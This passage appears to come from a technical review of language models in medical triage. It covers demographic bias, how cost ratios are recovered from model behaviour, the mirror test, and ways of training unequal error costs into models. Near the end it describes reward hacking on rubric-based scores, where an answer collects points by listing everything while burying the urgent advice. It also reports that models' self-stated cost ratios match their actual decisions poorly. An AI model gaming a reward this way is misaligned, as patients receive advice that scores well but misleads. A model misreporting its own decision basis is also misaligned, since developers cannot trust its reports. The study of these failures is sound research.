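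### Do the errors fall equally on all patients?

A model with a low overall rate of under-triage could still miss one group of patients much more often. To check, researchers usually change one detail of a case and see whether the answer changes. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) changed the sex and race in otherwise identical emergency records. The models, which are now old, often gave different answers for men and women, and the gap was largest within certain racial groups.

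Newer models can triage young men and women with the same symptoms very differently. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and morning nausea, and varied only age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of young men to the emergency department but only 6.7% of young women. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap disappeared at age 65.

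The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age, but more often considered a tumour for men. They seem more likely to have settled on a familiar diagnosis too early than to have adjusted reasonably for sex, because the women still had raised pressure in the head and failing vision, and the models rated their severity about as high as the men's. Adjusting for sex is reasonable when it changes the odds of a disease, and a small change in estimated risk can flip nearly every answer if the patient is close to the threshold. The experiment used only one set of symptoms, so it can't show how common the problem is.

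Mentioning a patient's race can make models treat a case as more urgent. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang in which teams of open models made decisions together. Adding the word "Black" to emergency cases made the decisions more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and never made them less urgent. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, by contrast, under-triaged Black patients more often than White ones. Without knowing how urgent each case was, nobody can tell whether the models over-triaged the cases with the word "Black" or under-triaged the same cases without it.

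Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas avoided that difficulty by using what later happened to real patients. They took emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Several models then chose which patient in each pair to see first. According to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026), when the records were neutral, the models picked the patient who later got worse much more often than chance. The team then added one detail to that patient's record, trying 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons.

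Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and the effect was harmful in every model and dataset. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

Part of this effect might be legitimate. If frequent visitors are less likely to get worse, a model should take that into account, and adding the label only to patients who did get worse would make a sensible adjustment look harmful. The comparison of wordings is therefore more convincing. Stigmatising language did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more damage than neutral language with the same meaning, such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions". A hospital could reduce that damage by removing stigmatising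 labels from the text it gives a model. The study doesn't give an under-triage rate because the models compared pairs of patients and didn't assign triage levels.

### Why the studies disagree

The share of emergencies in a test strongly affects the balance of errors. A quarter of the psychiatric cases were emergencies. If nine in ten had been, with the rest in the same proportions as before, the same chatbots would have made about six over-triage errors and five under-triage errors per 100 cases, which looks almost balanced. Rates for each level of urgency are therefore much easier to compare between studies than overall rates. Accuracy also depends on the share of emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy for six models, but half of its 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a model that sent everyone to the emergency department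 would have scored 50%.

The kind of case matters too. Without the Reddit posts, GPT-5-mini would fall from third to eighth of the 12 models on AcuityBench.

Free-text answers often under-triaged cases in AcuityBench but rarely did in the psychiatric study, where Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked for a one-sentence recommendation. With that request, the chatbots over-triaged 39.6% of cases and under-triaged 1.4%. A single sentence leaves no room to put the emergency advice at the end, which is likely one reason for the difference. AcuityBench's judge also scored the main recommendation, while the psychiatric study's judge scored the most urgent action mentioned, so the same paragraph could count as under-triage in AcuityBench and as correct in the psychiatric study.

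How serious a one-level error is depends on the triage scale. In IyawoBench it can mean a delay of hours, while in AcuityBench it can mean a delay of up to two days for an emergency. Clinicians in the psychiatric study agreed least about the two middle levels, so some of the chatbots' poor performance there probably reflects unclear cases. By contrast, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found the best results in the middle and the worst at the extremes.

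The reference standard depends on who sets it. AcuityBench used only emergency physicians, and Linzmayer and colleagues acknowledge that other specialists might judge urgency differently, particularly in mild cases. A family doctor who often sees minor illness might advise more people to stay home, and by that standard some of the model answers scored as correct would count as over-triage.

Some of the differences in results come from the products themselves. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test of OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, on the same vignettes that Mount Sinai used for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence missed emergencies only when the vignette gave symptoms without measurements.

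## Does telling a model the costs change its decisions?

The benchmarks above didn't specify how to weigh the two errors. A prompt can do so in a sentence or two, by stating how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. Recent large models mostly adjust their decisions in the right direction when given this instruction. Small and older models that answer without reasoning often don't, and some react to the size of the number regardless of which error it describes.

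The main evidence that telling a model the costs changes its decisions is the July 2026 triage study by Yamin and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They reused the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test to find out whether the missed emergencies came from misjudging the patients or from a badly placed threshold.

### Recovering a cost ratio from behaviour

A model's yes-or-no answers don't directly reveal its threshold, because a "no" could come from a low estimated risk or a high threshold. So the team asked about each patient twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model gave a single number for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now. In the other, it answered yes or no when asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately. Neither question mentioned costs.

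Suppose a model estimates four patients' probabilities of having an emergency at 5%, 15%, 25% and 60%, and sends only the last two to hospital. Its threshold for referral is between 15% and 25%. A threshold of t corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t, so the model acts as if a missed emergency were between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as a needless referral.

Real answers are messier. A model might refer someone at 12% and keep someone else at home at 30%, so no threshold fits every answer. The team therefore fitted a curve in which the chance of referral rises with the stated probability p. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had set out the general method, which for two options comes to

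chance of referral = 1 / (1 + exp(−[p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP])).

The part in square brackets is the expected cost of staying at home minus the expected cost of referral. The threshold is the value of p at which the two are equal, so the chance of referral is 50%. Fitting selects the pair of costs that makes the model's actual answers most likely. Only the ratio of the costs shows how the model weighs one error against the other, because doubling both doesn't change the threshold and only makes the switch from "no" to "yes" more abrupt.

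All of this assumes that a model's decision in one conversation is based on the probability it gives in another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on four diagnosis tasks. If the stated probability captured everything the model had inferred about a patient, also knowing its decision would not help predict whether the patient was ill. Knowing the decision did help, so the stated probabilities were incomplete, but the gap was small for the strongest models. The method also tolerates some noise. In the cost-ratio paper, random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical recovered ratio by at most 2.5%.

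It would be simpler to ask a model what cost ratio it uses, but the answer is unreliable. In the same paper, the costs that GPT-5 reported at its minimal reasoning setting matched only 24% of its decisions, while the costs recovered from its behaviour matched 82%. At high reasoning the figures were 58% and 75%. (The recovered costs have an advantage here, because the team fitted them to those decisions.)

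### Default ratios and stated ratios

Yamin and colleagues tested two models from each of three companies: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. They ran each model at three reasoning settings, for a total of 18 configurations.

They first checked how well the stated probabilities ranked the patients. The main set had 576 prompts, 64 of them emergencies. It left out 384 borderline prompts, for which the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. The four models in the main comparison, all run with high reasoning, had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 on this set. On a wider set of 1,248 prompts, which added textbook cases and counted the borderline patients as emergencies, the AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.94.

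With no costs stated, all 18 configurations leaned towards safety, some moderately and some strongly. A hospital that installs one of these models without mentioning costs therefore gets a cautious triage policy, but can't know how cautious it is until it measures the model's decisions.

Next, the team wrote a prompt that gave a numerical cost for each error, told the model that it had training in decision analysis, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. Across seven versions of the prompt, the ratio of the cost of a missed emergency to that of a needless referral ranged from 1:100 to 100:1. The team then worked out the ratio implied by the model's new decisions and compared it with the one in the prompt.

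GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their decisions when they answered without reasoning, and stayed cautious even when the prompt made needless referrals the worse error.

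The damped response of the Claude models may not matter much in practice. A ratio of 100:1 means a threshold of 1%, a ratio of 30:1 means a threshold of about 3%, and few patients fall between the two. No triage service would ask for a ratio of 1:100. The models that don't respond to the ratio are a bigger problem, because a hospital could write its priorities into the prompt and see no change in the model's decisions.

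Another version of the prompt gave the threshold itself, such as 9%, instead of the costs. The results were similar, so the unresponsive models probably weren't just failing to convert a cost ratio into a threshold.

The cost-ratio paper was less encouraging. Its four tasks asked for a diagnosis and allowed the model to defer, so each prompt stated three costs. GPT-5 moved away from the stated ratio in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The third option may have made the task harder, and the models were older, but a model that follows costs in a yes-or-no question may not do so when it has more choices.

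### Did ChatGPT Health have the wrong priorities?

Yamin and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an unstated preference against needless referrals rather than an inability to tell who was ill. They note that GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product, ranked the patients well. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by "roughly 50%" with no increase in false alarms.

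That improvement is larger than a change of priorities would normally bring. Lowering a threshold catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms, so a gain without more false alarms suggests that the earlier decisions made poor use of the model's own estimates. ChatGPT Health had this problem. It caught 48% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, and GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more at the same rate. The product's operating point was therefore below its model's ROC curve, where no choice of threshold could have put it. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that the product may not have followed any single set of priorities. The gap was smaller on the wider set of cases.

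The AUROC of 0.95–0.99 is also based on only four emergency vignettes, which cover an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Each has 16 variants, making 64 prompts. The other 512 prompts come from 32 vignettes, so the models were in effect ranking four patients above 32 others, with the borderline patients removed. This is evidence that they rank a serious asthma attack above Bell's palsy, but it is little evidence of how they would rank heart attacks or sepsis. The wider set has 40 emergency vignettes, but 28 of them are borderline, and a model may have been right to rate those patients below the clear emergencies. The first range therefore probably overstates how well the models rank patients, and the range for the wider set probably understates it.

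The team also asked a yes-or-no question, whereas ChatGPT Health chose among four levels of urgency. In all 33 of its misses, ChatGPT Health chose a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours, which the yes-or-no question doesn't offer. Seeing a doctor in a day or two is less dangerous than staying at home indefinitely, so a model with the same priorities could reasonably send fewer people to hospital when it can recommend an appointment. A cost ratio recovered from yes-or-no answers may not apply to a four-level scale.

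A third explanation is that the model judges the risk correctly and has sensible priorities, but loses the information in the last step before answering. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that small models' internal numbers separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly during the patient's description, but less well just before the answer letter. Such a loss would put a model's operating point below the curve, where ChatGPT Health's was. This is only a possibility, since nobody has looked inside GPT-5-mini in this way.

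When answering yes or no, GPT-5-mini had a default ratio that leaned towards safety, like every other model in the study. So if priorities explain the product's misses, they differed from those the bare model showed. They could have come from the four-level question or from instructions that OpenAI adds in the product. The team couldn't check, because the January version of ChatGPT Health is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't published its system prompt. The product's published answers agreed more often with GPT-5-mini's than with any other model's, which gives some support to the choice of model for the comparison.

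The study is good evidence that a prompt can change a capable model's decision threshold, but much weaker evidence about why ChatGPT Health missed the asthma attack.

### The mirror test

In September 2026, Liu, Ding and colleagues reported a far worse result in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They tested two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, older models that anyone can download. The test used 768 women from a public diabetes dataset, each described by eight facts such as age, blood glucose and body mass index. The models had to classify each woman's risk of developing diabetes as HIGH or LOW, in one word and without reasoning. The prompt stated how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm, with 11 ratios from 1:20 to 20:1.

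The models had the information they needed. A simple classifier trained on their internal numbers picked out the women with diabetes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as ordinary statistical models do on the same data. A similar classifier could tell whether the prompt made missed cases or false alarms the worse error. (In the early layers it did so perfectly, but that is unsurprising, because the two kinds of prompt are worded differently.)

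The mirror test checks whether a model uses the stated costs correctly. The model should become more likely to answer HIGH when the cost of a missed case rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and less likely when the cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a missed case. If its answers shift the same way both times, the model is reacting to the number 20 and not to what it means. A model passes if its answers for most patients shift in the right direction in both cases.

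The team ran the test with three wordings. The original used the terms "false negative" and "false positive" with short explanations, wording A dropped those terms, and wording B compared a "missed diagnosis" with an "unnecessary alert". The table shows the average factor by which the odds of HIGH changed. The first number should be above 1 and the second below 1.

| Model | Wording | Missed case goes from 2 to 20 times as bad | False alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad | Passes? |
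| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 2.04 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | A | 1.20 | 1.04 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | B | 0.87 | 0.80 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original | 1.58 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | A | 1.16 | 1.29 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | B | 0.23 | 1.09 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 1.08 | 1.12 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A | 1.39 | 1.24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | B | 1.15 | 1.12 | No |
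| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 1.31 | 1.31 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | A | 1.12 | 1.04 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | B | 0.66 | 0.60 | No |

Only 2 of the 12 combinations pass. Qwen 2.5 7B is the clearest example of a model reacting to the number alone. With the original wording, the larger number raised the odds of HIGH by 31% whichever error it described, and with wording B it lowered them by about the same amount in both cases. Qwen 2.5 32B passes with the original wording, but with wording B a higher cost for missed cases cut the odds of HIGH by more than three quarters. A hospital that tested this model with the original wording but deployed it with wording B would make it less cautious by raising the stated cost of missed cases.

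Even the two passes are weak responses. The stated cost rose tenfold, while the odds changed by a factor of about two at most. (A model could still follow the costs correctly without a tenfold change, since its answer depends only on whether HIGH is more likely than LOW.)

The count of 2 in 12 depends somewhat on which costs the team compared. When they repeated the test with costs of 10 and 2, five combinations passed by the same majority rule, including Llama 3.1 70B with all three wordings. One of the five passed very narrowly, with 50.8% of patients moving the right way on the false-alarm side. The team also checked whether the answers shifted in the right order across all five costs on each side. The two combinations that pass in the table had 78% and 85% of patients in the right order on both sides, and no other combination had more than 38%.

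### Why one study found control and the other didn't

Reasoning probably explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues allowed only one-word answers, without reasoning, and the models that ignored the costs in the triage study also answered without reasoning. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compared six small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with and without reasoning, on yes-or-no decisions from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine and finance. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same reply. When they reasoned step by step, that share fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models but was still at least 15% for the smaller ones.

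A model's capability also matters. GPT-5.4 followed the costs with minimal reasoning, and only the two larger models passed in the diabetes study. But a larger model from an older generation can still do badly, as Qwen 2.5 32B did with wording B.

The tasks also differed in a way that favours the triage study. Whether someone should go to hospital depends on the costs of the two errors, but a woman's risk of diabetes doesn't, so a model could defensibly keep its HIGH or LOW answers fixed as the costs changed. The triage prompt also told the model to minimise expected cost, whereas the diabetes prompt stated the costs without saying how to use them. These differences could explain why a model didn't respond to the costs, but not why it moved in the wrong direction.

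The mirror test is also stricter because it compares a cost of 2 with a cost of 20 for the same error, so a model gets no credit for identifying which error is worse. The two larger models gave somewhat different answers depending on which error the prompt made worse, but they did not respond reliably to how much worse it was. That might be enough for a service that only wants more caution than the default, but not for one that wants a ratio of 10:1 rather than 50:1.

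Results from outside medicine suggest that telling a model the costs does not reliably control its decisions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave trivia questions to open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and told them to answer only if their chance of being right was above a threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that named "I abstain" as a permitted reply raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have made them decline more often, but it changed the share by less than one percentage point with the added line and lowered it by 5.5 points without the line. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the same failure on harder questions, where models of varying ability kept answering almost everything as the penalty for a wrong answer rose.

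A hospital therefore can't infer from the triage study that its own model and prompt will work. It can run its own mirror test without much expense by stating several cost ratios in several wordings and checking whether referrals rise and fall as they should.

### Setting the threshold outside the model

A service can also avoid the problem by asking the model only for a probability and having ordinary software compare it with a threshold. Yamin and colleagues suggest fitting the threshold on a modest sample of local cases that clinicians have reviewed, as they did for each model with the vignettes.

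If the fitted threshold for a poorly calibrated model is 30%, the hospital could apply it in software or write the equivalent ratio, 2.3:1, in the prompt. Software seems safer, since a prompt works only if the model follows it, and the Claude models followed it only partway.

This arrangement has two other advantages. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of referrals, whereas the models in the diabetes study sometimes changed their decisions in the wrong direction. The model also never sees the costs, so they can't distort its estimate of the risk. In the October experiments by Yamin and colleagues, when small models answered directly, mentioning the payoffs shifted their stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, even though the evidence was the same.

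The threshold has to be calibrated on patients like those the model will triage, though. Moon tested an external threshold on trivia questions. When it was calibrated on questions from the test set itself, it did better at the 50% threshold than simply offering the model "I abstain" as an answer. When it was calibrated on a different set of trivia questions, it did worse than that option at the 75% threshold. The triage study chose its thresholds and plotted their results on the same vignettes, so it doesn't test this risk.

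A modest sample may also be too small. If 5% of callers have an emergency, 200 reviewed cases contain about ten emergencies, so catching one more or one fewer changes the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. Measuring a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 percentage points takes about 73 emergencies, or nearly 1,500 callers picked at random. A service could save work by adding confirmed emergencies from its records, as long as it then weights emergencies and non-emergencies to match their shares among its real callers.

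A threshold also cannot separate patients to whom the model gives the same probability. The small models in the October experiments tended to give round probabilities, and the weaker models in the triage study gave probabilities within a narrow range. If a model gives 10% to a large group of callers, the service must refer all of them or none.

The patient reads a written message, not a probability. If the software decides to refer a patient at a 12% probability of an emergency and the model then writes the message, the model may correctly say that an emergency is unlikely, and the patient may stay home. A product built this way has to tell the model that the referral decision is final and check that the message states that decision first.

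## How can unequal costs be trained into a model?

Ordinary software can apply a decision threshold only if the model provides a usable probability, and many products only give advice. Developers can instead build the unequal costs into training, so that the model's own answers become more cautious. For a classifier, this usually has the same effect as moving the threshold. Training a language model this way can change behaviour that a threshold can't affect, and it sometimes reduces under-triage and over-triage at once, but the cost ratio implied by the model's behaviour rarely matches the one the developer set.

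### Weighting emergencies

A classifier learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on cases with known answers. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If the classifier gives an emergency a probability of q, the loss is −log q when the patient had an emergency and −log(1 − q) when they didn't, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. To make missed emergencies count more, a developer can multiply the loss on every emergency by a weight w.

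Take a large group of patients who look identical to the model, a share p of whom have an emergency. The average loss for the group is

−w × p × log q − (1 − p) × log(1 − q).

This is lowest where wp / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q), which gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The output q equals p when there is no weighting (w = 1), but weighting makes its odds w times too high. The output is above 0.5 exactly when wp is larger than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 1 / (w + 1). So a model trained with a weight of 10 and a threshold of 0.5 refers the same patients as an unweighted model with a threshold of 1/11, which is the right threshold for a cost ratio of 10 to 1.

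The outputs are no longer probabilities, though. With a weight of 10, a real risk of 5% appears as 34% and a real risk of 20% as 71%. The correction is

p = q / (q + w × (1 − q)),

so an output of 90% means a risk of 47%. A hospital that shows nurses the raw number without this correction is exaggerating every patient's risk.

If a model is flexible enough to learn the true risks and has plenty of data, weighting doesn't change the order of the patients, because q always rises with p. The ROC curve therefore stays the same. A simpler model can't fit every kind of patient well, so the weights influence where it makes its mistakes, which can improve or worsen the ranking.

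Resampling the training data has the same effect as weighting. Including each emergency ten times is equivalent to giving it a weight of 10. Discarding nine in ten of the non-emergencies shifts the odds by as much but wastes data. If a developer uses both resampling and weighting, their effects multiply. Suppose 5% of patients have an emergency, and a developer resamples until half the training cases are emergencies, then gives each emergency a weight of 10. Resampling raises the odds of an emergency 19-fold and the weight raises them another tenfold, so the model behaves as if a missed emergency were 190 times as bad as a needless referral.

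Many developers weight each class by how rare it is instead of choosing a cost ratio. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) describes three models trained on recorded triage interviews in Lille, one of which was weighted this way. Only 4 of the 657 patients were in the most urgent level, compared with 354 in the most common one, so each of those four counted nearly 90 times as much as a patient in the most common level. However, no weighting can make four patients representative of everyone who arrives close to death. The model got every training case right but only about half of the validation cases. Its headline agreement of 90.0% is the average of those two results over the whole dataset, so it probably includes the training cases.

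Weighting also can't supply information that a model lacks. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested conventional classifiers on patients' messages, with and without class balancing. In both settings, their rates of severe under-triage (at least two levels too low) were between 26.9% and 30.8%. The four best language models made no such errors on the same messages.

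### Penalties on an ordered scale

With several triage levels, the loss can depend on how far wrong an answer is and in which direction. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty for each level of error, with a higher rate for under-triage than for over-triage, and averages it over the probabilities the model gives to each level. Suppose a patient belongs in level 2, and the model gives 10% to level 1, 30% to level 3 and 10% to level 4. If the penalty per level is 3 for under-triage and 1 for over-triage, the average penalty is 3 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6.

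Such a penalty can't be the whole loss, because it is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the level with the lowest expected penalty. A model trained on it alone would learn to be certain of every patient's triage level. Qiang and colleagues therefore added it to a more conventional loss. They trained the model at four penalty ratios on two public collections of emergency records, with nurses' triage levels as the reference standard.

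| Penalty ratio | MIMIC-IV-ED: under-triage | MIMIC-IV-ED: over-triage | MC-MED: under-triage | MC-MED: over-triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 19.8% |

The model responds in the right direction, but less than the numbers suggest. A hospital with a true ratio of 5 to 1 should accept up to five extra over-triage errors to avoid one under-triage error. Raising the penalty ratio from 3 to 5 added only about two for each one avoided, in both collections, so the model trained at "5" stops well short of what such a hospital would want. The likely reason is that the penalty is one of several terms in the loss, and the others mostly reward accuracy. (The comparison is rough, since some errors are larger than one level.)

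Calibration didn't obviously suffer. At a ratio of 3, the average calibration error on MIMIC-IV-ED was 0.021, compared with 0.031 for a simpler version of the model. But that measure is usually based only on the model's confidence in the level it chose, so it could miss a general drift towards urgency. A more useful comparison would have been the same model trained at a ratio of 1, with the costs applied to its probabilities afterwards. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether training on the penalties achieved anything that applying a cost matrix after training wouldn't.

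### Teaching a language model by example

The simplest way to train a language model for triage is fine-tuning, or further training on cases paired with the right answer. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use a cost ratio. The model learns to reproduce the labels, so any caution has to come from them. If the labels come from a clinician who refers everyone with more than a 9% risk, the model learns to refer the same people, but it doesn't learn which of them had a 10% risk and which had a 90% risk.

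In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), Aljohani, Ho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict the triage levels nurses had assigned in about 117,000 visits to a children's emergency department. On 353 other visits, under-triage fell from 20.7% to 13.4% and over-triage from 31.0% to 12.5%. Fine-tuning the model instead on 245 practice cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook reduced under-triage too, but over-triage was 36.7%.

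Fine-tuning on the hospital's own records reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold could not have done. But GPT-4o, an older general model, is better than the fine-tuned model if an under-triage error is ten times as bad as an over-triage error. GPT-4o under-triaged only 7.4% of the same visits and over-triaged 49.6%. Compared with the fine-tuned model, it made about six extra over-triage errors for each under-triage error it avoided. The ratio is about the same if only errors across the line between levels 2 and 3 count. GPT-4o did, however, disagree with the nurses on more than half the visits.

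Aljohani and colleagues also tried a vote among three copies of the fine-tuned model, with one copy instructed to put safety first and ties going to the more urgent level. Two copies without that instruction will mostly outvote the one that has it, and under-triage rose to 25.0%.

Nurses' labels are a doubtful training target. At this hospital the over-triage rate for level 3 routinely exceeds 25%, and physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases agreed with the nurse's level in 74. So the fall in "over-triage" partly means that the model now over-triages the same patients as nurses do. The model also learns to miss the patients whom nurses tend to miss. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, notes that nurses in the Kaiser Permanente audit under-triaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often than others. Weighting emergencies by 10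 makes this worse, because the under-triaged patients are labeled non-urgent and the model learns to rate similar patients the same way. Labels based on what later happened to the patient would avoid that particular problem.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same message, and a reviewer marks the better one. A pair records which answer is better but not by how much, so a missed emergency and a needless trip count the same unless the developer weights the pairs. If reviewers know how each case turned out and prefer "go to hospital" for a share p of the patients who look alike, weighting the pairs where they preferred it by w makes the model favour referral when p is above 1 / (w + 1), as with the weighted loss. This assumes that the model started out neutral between the two answers. Common methods such as direct preference optimisation keep a model close to where it started,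 so one that began by under-triaging will still do so to some extent. If the reviewers don't know the outcome and choose the cautious answer themselves, the pairs already reflect their cost ratio, and adding a weight of 10 would count it twice.

### Rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and a program scores them, so unequal costs look easy to include. Suppose a correct decision earns +1, over-triage −1 and under-triage −10. For a patient with probability p of an emergency, the average reward for referral is

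p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

and for keeping them at home it is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p.

Suppose a model scores +1 for a correct decision, −1 for a false alarm and −10 for a missed emergency. If p is the probability of an emergency, referral has the higher expected score when 13p > 2, so the threshold is 2/13, or about 15%. This is higher than the 1/11 that a 10 to 1 ratio would give, because an error also loses the reward for being right. Missing an emergency scores 11 points less than catching it, and a false alarm scores 2 points less than correctly advising the patient to stay at home, so the ratio is 5.5 to 1. Scoring correct decisions at 0 would restore the 10 to 1 ratio, as would keeping the +1 and changing the under-triage penalty to −19.

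The training algorithm can undo the penalties as well. A popular one, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer the same case several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The original version then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If the only two answers are "refer" and "stay at home", that division cancels the effect of the penalty's size, so an 11-point gap on an emergency pushes the model as hard as a 2-point gap on a mild case, and the threshold returns to 50%. Leaving out the division fixes this. The model also learns nothing from a case if all its sampled answers are the same wrong one, because their rewards are equal. A model that reliably under-triages asthma attacks might therefore never learn the better answer.

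Published triage models trained with unequal rewards seem to be rare. The nearest recent system, from *TIR-EC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), predicts what will happen to patients already in the emergency department, including whether their vital signs will soon deteriorate. Its training rewards accurate probabilities and leaves out the costs of errors. The main part of the reward is 1 − (p − t)², where p is the model's stated risk and t is a target. If t were simply 1 for patients who deteriorated and 0 for the rest, the model would do best by stating the true risk.

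Hu and colleagues instead take the target t from a conventional statistical model, but move it to 50% whenever that model is on the wrong side of 50%. This distorts the answer slightly. If the conventional model correctly gives a group of patients a 10% risk of deteriorating, the target is 50% for the one in ten who deteriorate and 10% for the rest, so the best answer is 14%. A hospital could allow for this by fitting its threshold on local cases.

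Training helped the small language model (Qwen3-4B) catch a much larger share of deteriorations. Even a version that didn't use the conventional model's probabilities caught 41.7%, up from 16.7% before training, and about a third of its alarms were correct both before and after. But the percentages are consistent with a test that included only 36 patients who deteriorated, in which case the model would have caught 15 instead of 6 and raised 30 false alarms instead of 11.

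Rewarding probabilities also protects calibration, but rewarding decisions does not. A model rewarded only for referring the right people gets no extra reward for distinguishing a 15% risk from a 90% one if both warrant referral. *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts risks from hospital measurements taken over time rather than triaging patients, had an average calibration error of 0.180 after fine-tuning alone. With reinforcement learning added, it was the best calibrated of the systems compared on every benchmark and ranked patients a little better.

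### Scoring whole answers with a rubric

A chatbot's answer is a few paragraphs of advice, so a developer often needs to score more than the triage level. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, scores each conversation against its own list of criteria, adding points for desirable content and subtracting points for harmful content. One of its seven themes is emergency referrals, which covers both failing to escalate and escalating unnecessarily, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). Developers can also use this kind of score as a reward in training.

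Rubric points don't translate directly into a cost ratio. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score is the points earned divided by all the positive points available, so negative points reduce only the numerator. In an invented example, an answer to an emergency earns 10 of 30 available points for sending the user to hospital, while an answer to a mild case with 20 available points loses 5 for doing the same. Failing to send the emergency user to hospital lowers the score by 33 percentage points, and sending the mild case there lowers it by 25. The ratio between the two errors is 2 to 1 in points but only 1.3 to 1 in scores, and adding more positive criteria to the emergency rubric would lower it further. The answer that missed the emergency can also still score 67% by being clear, thorough and kind.

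In HealthBench, 76.1% of the criteria reward the presence of something, and 22.5% concern the absence of something. Training on such a score encourages a model to mention everything, including the emergency department. An answer that recommends a routine appointment and lists the reasons to go to hospital at the end might collect most of the points, whatever the patient does after reading it. Reward hacking means exploiting a score without doing what its designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found the same patterns on HealthBench as in its main experiments, though weaker, but didn't test triage separately.

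*Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses HealthBench's many criteria into 29 general ones that are easier to use as rewards. These criteria come from HealthBench's theme on health data tasks, so they offer little guidance on balancing under-triage against over-triage. For triage, scoring the level of urgency separately seems safer than giving it a few points within a long list of criteria.

### A program that evolved

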